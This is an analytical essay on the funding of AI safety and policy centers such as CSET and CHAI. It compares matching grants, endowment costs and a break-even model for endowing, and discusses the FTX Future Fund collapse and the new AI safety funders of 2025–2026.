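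Other donors do not appear to have taken over. Counting each donor at the bottom of their band, the gifts CSET lists for 2025 total about $2.4 million, one-sixth of the yearly average from Open Philanthropy. The real total could be several times higher, because the top band starts at $1 million and has no upper limit. In her letter in the same annual report, Toner tells donors that "focused investment will have outsized impact" on the center's four priorities. Such appeals are normal in annual reports, but the center now has more reason to make them.

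CHAI's sources of funding are even harder to determine. The center held its tenth annual workshop in 2026, but its professors could run a modest program without a grant renewal, and outsiders could easily miss a smaller intake of students and postdocs.

### Matching grants and handovers

A matching grant is one way to prepare a center for its founder's departure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker supported mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, introduced matching pledges in 2025. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes the donor's promise to add a fixed amount, such as 0.5, 1 or 3 dollars, for each dollar of outside donations, up to a limit. Applicants who accepted this arrangement scored higher in the fund's evaluation. The arrangement was partly meant to help grantees raise money independently.

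To claim a $3 million pledge, a center has to raise $6 million elsewhere at a matching rate of 0.5, $3 million at a rate of 1, and only $1 million at a rate of 3. A low rate gives a center more reason to find new donors but is more likely to leave part of the pledge unclaimed.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, used a matching pledge in its 2025 fundraiser, its first since 2019. Individual supporters gave $1,802,437, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added about $1.6 million. The total was a little over half of the $6 million goal. Many donations came in the last few days of the year, as supporters tried to secure the whole match. The pledge evidently motivated them, although some might have given as much anyway.

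Until 2023, CSET's donors other than Open Philanthropy gave between $1.8 million and $4.3 million a year. If Open Philanthropy had only matched their gifts dollar for dollar, CSET would have received $3.6 million to $8.6 million a year, between a fifth and a half of its actual funding. Matching works best when a center already has many supporters, and funder-initiated centers usually begin with one. A founding donor that wants to leave would therefore have to reduce its share over several years.

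### What an endowment would cost

A typical endowment pays out about 4.5 percent of its value each year and relies on investment returns above that to keep up with inflation. At that rate, funding a yearly budget requires an endowment a little over 22 times the budget.

CHAI's renewal averaged $2.4 million a year. Replacing it would take an endowment of about $53 million, three times what the center has received in direct grants. Open Philanthropy's three grants for CSET's work on AI and security averaged $14.6 million a year from 2019 to 2025. Replacing them would take an endowment of about $324 million, roughly three times what they provided and about four-fifths of the total Open Philanthropy granted in 2021.

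A donor could also fund a center for a long but limited period by letting it spend the capital as well as the returns. The table uses an assumed return of 4.5 percent a year above inflation.

| How long the money lasts | CHAI at $2.4 million a year | CSET at $14.6 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $10.5 million | $64 million |
| 10 years | $19 million | $115 million |
| 20 years | $31 million | $189 million |
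| Forever | $53 million | $324 million |

About 41 percent of the cost of a permanent endowment pays for the years after the first 20, so a 20-year fund offers a donor interested mainly in the next two decades nearly everything an endowment does for much less money.

The assumption about returns is not cautious. If investments earn only 3.5 percent above inflation while the center keeps spending 4.5 percent, the endowment loses about 1 percent of its real value each year and is nearly a fifth smaller after 20 years.

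### The case against endowing

A donor that renews its grants every few years can move its money when it finds a better use, and it does not have to trust future directors it has never met. If AI matters most in the near future, the donor can also spend the money while research and advice still make a difference.

All three arguments depend on how likely the donor is to regret tying up its money. Let *h* be the chance, in any given year, that the donor would rather use its money elsewhere from then on. Let *r* be the endowment's annual return, all of which it pays out. If the donor counts the center's work as worthless after that point, a dollar in the endowment is worth *r*/(*r* + *h*) times as much as a dollar the donor keeps and can redirect. Endowing breaks even if the security it brings makes each year of the center's work more valuable by a fraction *h*/*r*.

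| Yearly chance of regret (*h*) | Worth of an endowed dollar, with *r* at 4.5% | Improvement needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82 cents | 22% |
| 5% | 47 cents | 111% |
| 10% | 31 cents | 222% |

This overstates the case against endowing, because a center the donor no longer prefers may still do useful work. But the table shows why donors who expect to change their minds seldom endow anything. At a 5 percent chance of regret, the added security would have to more than double the value of the center's work to justify an endowment.

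The value of *h* for these centers is uncertain. Ford supported Resources for the Future for about 25 years before changing its priorities, which would suggest an *h* of about 4 percent a year if that case were typical. Open Philanthropy has increased its support for both centers and has not publicly expressed regret about either.

A funder that is free to redirect its money is also free to give more. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $8.5 million in April 2025 and nearly three times as much eighteen months later. Endowing Epoch with the first sum would have given it about $380,000 a year. Staged grants suit a young organization whose best size is still unknown, such as CSET in 2019.

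The doubt about future leaders is more serious for CSET than for CHAI. CSET has had three directors in seven years, and the university formally appoints them. Schneider told Toner in ChinaTalk that he thinks CSET exists only because of Matheny, since it took "an exceptional person they trusted" to interest funders in the risks of Chinese AI. If he is right, an endowment in 2019 would have committed money to an institution when the funder was really backing a man who left two years later. But Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.9 million five months after Matheny left. A change of director does not automatically make a donor regret its gift, so any reasonable estimate of *h* is lower than CSET's rate of turnover.

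A permanent policy center is most useful if AI progress is slow. In the same interview, Toner called the idea that AI progress may stay "jagged" underrated. She meant that AI could remain very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others, which would slow progress and give governments time to learn. If AI systems instead automated AI research and made ten years of progress in six months, she thought, governments would have no time to set up a commission and debate its report. A donor who expects such fast progress should spend its money now, though a think tank may not be the best use of it.

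The donors' plans weaken the case against endowing in one respect. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, described Good Ventures as approaching the level of spending that suits its founders' ambition to spend down, which means giving away their fortune instead of maintaining a permanent foundation. Such donors do not need to preserve the capital. They also cannot renew a grant indefinitely, so any center meant to outlast them will eventually need an endowment or other donors.

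### What an endowment would give a center

Supporters of endowment expect it to bring independence, easier recruitment and survival.

An endowment lets a center's staff publish reports without worrying that they will endanger the next grant. The benefit is probably modest for CHAI and CSET, because Open Philanthropy already gave them long grants with few conditions, and there is no clear evidence that it steered their findings. A permanent gift can also restrict a center more than a renewable one. CHAI's research has moved well beyond its 2016 topics, and an endowment limited to those topics would have made this harder. An endowment should therefore have a broadly worded purpose.

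The recruitment argument is strongest for people who make long commitments. Even a five-year grant does not cover the full degree of a doctoral student who joins in its third year. CSET's analysts need less certainty about funding because they often move to government after a few years. Its data team needs more, since tools such as the Map of Science lose their value if nobody maintains them.

The Kavli institutes are one test of whether an endowment keeps a center alive. The Kavli Foundation, established by the businessman Fred Kavli in 2000, has endowed about 20 university institutes in astrophysics, nanoscience, neuroscience and theoretical physics. In 2013 it started one at Berkeley that studies energy at the scale of atoms and molecules. The plan was for a $20 million endowment, half from the foundation and half raised by the university.

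At a 4.5 percent payout, a $20 million endowment provides $900,000 a year. That is too little to run a large institute, but the professors already have posts and government grants, so the endowment only has to pay for things those grants rarely cover, such as fellowships, meetings and early experiments. The university also has a reason to keep the institute open because it provided half of the endowment.

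This model would fit CHAI well. The $12 million that Open Philanthropy spent on the 2021 renewal would have covered the foundation's half of such an endowment, with about $2 million left over. CHAI would then have had a permanent income of $900,000 a year, less than two-fifths of the renewal's yearly amount, and would have had to raise the rest from other sources. The same endowment would do little for CSET, where that income would pay for perhaps four of its 50 staff.

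An endowment protects a center from its donors but not from its host, which usually holds the money and can still restrict hiring or close the center. A hiring freeze kept Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from spending much of the money it had, and the freeze would also have applied to a permanent fund under the same faculty. A donor that endows a university center should settle in advance what happens to the capital if the university closes it.

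### When the donor fails

The FTX Future Fund is a stark recent example of a donor failing. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the fund in February 2022 to support work on the long-term future, including AI safety. Within months it had committed well over $100 million. On November 10 its staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding its customers.

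Some grantees lost money they had been promised and had planned around. Open Philanthropy invited applications from these groups, although it had already scaled back its own plans for the year. The collapse removed a large new donor and left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

Other grantees had received their money and had to decide whether to keep it. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, decided to return $1.25 million because it believed the money belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Stanford University promised to return its FTX gifts.

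American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's administrators recover some payments made in the two years before the filing. A charity is more exposed than a supplier because it gave nothing of commercial value in return. Even an endowment from FTX would have been at risk in 2022. A large university can repay a gift it has already spent, but a small nonprofit may have to close.

CSET does not list the Future Fund among its donors. Its main donor's fortune is much older and comes mostly from a public company, so a similar collapse is unlikely. But any risk to the donor's money strengthens the case for endowing. If the donor's money has a yearly chance *d* of disappearing, the improvement needed to break even falls from *h*/*r* to (*h* − *d*)/(*r* + *d*). With *h* at 5 percent and *d* at 3 percent, endowing is worthwhile if security makes the center's work 27 percent more valuable, compared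 with 111 percent if *d* is zero. If the donor's failure is as likely as its regret (*d* = *h*), any improvement is enough.

### New donors

AI safety has more large donors now than when the two centers opened. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* compares what the main funders gave to the field in 2025 with what they expect to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Full-time staff on AI safety |
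|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Not given here |

If these forecasts are right, Coefficient Giving will give much more, but its share of the four funders' giving will fall from 82 to 59 percent. The figures may count some money twice. The forecasts also make a lack of money for AI safety an unlikely reason for the missing renewals, should Coefficient Giving decide not to renew its support for CHAI or CSET.

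None of the other three appears on CSET's donor list, and no grant from them to CHAI is public. CSET's large 2025 gifts, from Google.org and Falls, came from outside this group, as did a gift of $100,000 to $999,999 from Eric Schmidt. The OpenAI Foundation could afford to replace Open Philanthropy's $15 million a year, but it controls an AI company that CSET studies and whose board once included Toner. With two staff, the foundation also has little capacity to investigate many small grants, so it may prefer to make a few large ones to established organizations.

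FAR.AI, the safety organization that Gleave helped to found, has benefited most visibly from the wider choice of donors. It secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and CSET itself, which runs a research grants program. But most of CSET's money came from Open Philanthropy, so the support from CSET and Coefficient Giving probably comes from the same donors. A center that wants protection from the loss of a donor needs to know how many original sources its money has, which a list of supporters may not show.
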